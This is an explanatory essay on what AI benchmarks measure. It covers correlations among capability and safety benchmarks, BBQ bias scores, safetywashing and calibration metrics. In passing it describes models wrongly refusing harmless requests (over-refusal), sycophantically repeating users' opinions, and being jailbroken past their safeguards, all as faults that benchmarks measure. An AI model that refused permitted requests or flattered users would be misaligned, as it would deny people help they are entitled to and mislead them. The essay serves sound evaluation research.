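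Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict the highest scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant, and a single task accounted for about 70% of it.

Removing the effect of model size can also remove real differences in ability. Comparing only children of the same age removes the link between shoe size and reading, but it also hides the real improvement in reading between ages 4 and 16. Larger models may likewise be better at reasoning, in which case adjusting for size discards part of what a reasoning benchmark should measure.

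### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, by contrast, often correlated weakly, and some pairs of refusal, safety detection or bias benchmarks correlated negatively. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Modeling separate abilities improved the item-level predictions by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same concept, compared with 0.012 for the equivalent capability pairs.

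Weak correlation can be a sign of a bad test, but some constructs consist of parts that have no reason to correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* gives the example of the APGAR score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. A baby can have a good heart rate and poor muscle tone, and a doctor would not drop muscle tone from the score just because it correlates weakly with the other signs. Safety may be similar. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still reveal someone's address, so people who care about both need to test both.

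Random error also lowers correlations. Two tests of the same ability will correlate at only about 0.5 if each has a reliability of 0.5. A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks could therefore mean that one is invalid, that they cover different kinds of bias, or that their scores are noisy. Researchers can measure the noise by repeating the tests. To choose between the other two explanations, they need a clear definition of what each benchmark is supposed to measure, and many benchmarks lack one.

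Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal benchmarks cannot detect. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. Language models graded both kinds of benchmark, and several benchmarks supplied both the harmful and the harmless requests. Those similarities should have raised the correlation, so the negative result is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, as the designers of over-refusal benchmarks intended.

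A general reluctance to answer could explain part of the pattern, since it would raise one score and lower the other. But if it explained the whole pattern and the tests were reliable, the correlation would be much closer to −1.

### The effect of answer format

The researchers also tested whether the correlation between two benchmarks depended more on a shared concept or a shared format. The formats were multiple-choice questions, written answers that a program compares with a key, and written answers that a language model grades. In a regression that included both concept and format, format had a coefficient of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they reduced format to whether a language model did the grading, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

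A regression cannot separate the effects of format and concept well here, because every benchmark graded by a language model tested refusal or over-refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. The most direct evidence comes from that one benchmark, a multiple-choice test whose rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal tests.

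Bias benchmarks provide a better comparison because several of them report separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree well, and so should race scores. But the gender and race scores from a single benchmark agreed far better than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. Models may well have similar levels of gender and racial bias, which would explain the agreement within a benchmark, but not the poor agreement between benchmarks on the same kind of bias.

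### A bias score that follows reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". The last option is correct because the passage does not include this information. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the information is missing, and both mistakes lower its accuracy equally.

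The researchers tested whether BBQ accuracy belonged with bias benchmarks or reasoning benchmarks. They subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In the same test, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated much more strongly with its own group than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks, with differences between −0.52 and −0.62.

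Burnell and colleagues had already found that BBQ loaded strongly on their reasoning factor. But BBQ was the only bias task in their data, so their analysis could not have produced a separate bias factor.

The gym item may not be the main reason for the link with reasoning. BBQ accuracy averages ambiguous questions with questions whose answer is given in the passage. If the passage said that Maria lifts much heavier weights than John, for example, the answer would be Maria. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the two sets separately on 26 chat models. The correlation between accuracy and general capability was 0.77 for the questions with a clear answer and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. If newer models behave the same way, the questions with a clear answer probably make BBQ accuracy look like a reasoning score, and reporting the two sets separately would help more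 than dropping the benchmark.

The distinction matters because developers rely on BBQ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark reported for the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. BBQ also has a bias score, but developers report it less often.

### Safety scores that rise with general capability

Ren and colleagues examined how many safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. They combined each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks into one number, using the weighted sum that varies most across models. This number accounted for about 71% of the variance in chat models' scores on those benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this number and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer.

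| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −0.50 |
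| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.89 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and advertise the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The choice of metric can decide which group a benchmark falls into. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is 95% confident in every answer and right 95% of the time, while model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.05 for A and 0.24 for B, where lower is better. Across the chat models, better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy,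 compared with 0.20 for a metric that measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may repeat fewer misconceptions, and if so, scores on a valid test of misconceptions should rise with capability. But a developer who wants credit for safety work would need to show that the score rose more than the gain in capability would predict.

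A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation near zero. A strong negative correlation is also easy to misread. Making a model more capable does not improve its WMDP score, but the correlation of −0.89 means that the WMDP ranking is nearly the reverse of the capability ranking. WMDP therefore adds little information about how these models differ, although it could still show whether a method for removing dangerous knowledge works on a particular model.

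The models in that study are now old. In the newer comparison of 53 models, the pattern was similar but weaker for benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. On average, the absolute correlations of these benchmarks with capability benchmarks were only 0.04 higher than with benchmarks of other safety concepts.

### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Zhu used data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, covering 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 96 model configurations. The same model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis, then tested the hypotheses in two ways.

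The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variance than would normally be expected from a table of random numbers of the same size. Only one factor met this threshold, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor and failed the test. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that single factor.

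The predictive test estimates scores on one held-out economic benchmark from scores on the other 11. Predictions from the simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and predictions from three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, so the evidence here favoured the view that the benchmarks measure more than one capability.

The results are compatible because a new factor has to account for a lot of shared variance before it stands out from random data, especially with only 96 configurations, while a prediction can improve with much less. Failing to find a new factor therefore does not show that the economic benchmarks add nothing.

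The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the gain is not specific to economic work. The other three economic benchmarks were among the 11 predictors, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall.

The number of capabilities that researchers find depends partly on their rules for counting them. Zhu found one factor in 12 benchmarks, Burnell and colleagues found three in 27 tasks, and a study by Maimon and colleagues, which Zhu cites, found eight in 44 benchmarks. None of these numbers alone is enough to show whether reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in language models.

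### Evidence from real use

Benchmarks can agree with each other for reasons unrelated to usefulness, such as a shared format or similar training data. Results from real use are less likely to share these features with a benchmark. For example, a study could check whether the pump-failure detectors that rank highest on a benchmark also catch the most failures over the next year.

Little evidence of this kind exists. Gevers and Daelemans tested whether common-sense benchmarks predicted results on other tasks, but those tasks were also small tests. Zhu describes work by Wan and colleagues in which benchmarks built around particular occupations usually matched or beat general ones at predicting scores on GDPval, one of the four economic benchmarks. That comparison covered ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark. Zhu says it remains an open question whether scores predict performance on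 real professional tasks.

METR's study, in which project maintainers reviewed the code, comes closer, but it covered only five models, too few to show much about whether the benchmark ranks models in the right order for practical use.

A convincing study would need many more systems. If 12 detectors' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the failures they caught, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.83. With 53 detectors, it would run from about 0.27 to 0.68. Companies also tend to use only systems that score well, and this narrow range of scores makes a real relationship harder to detect.

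For language models, researchers would also have to check that the benchmark predicts success at work better than release date does. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so nearly any benchmark on which they score higher would appear to predict that success.
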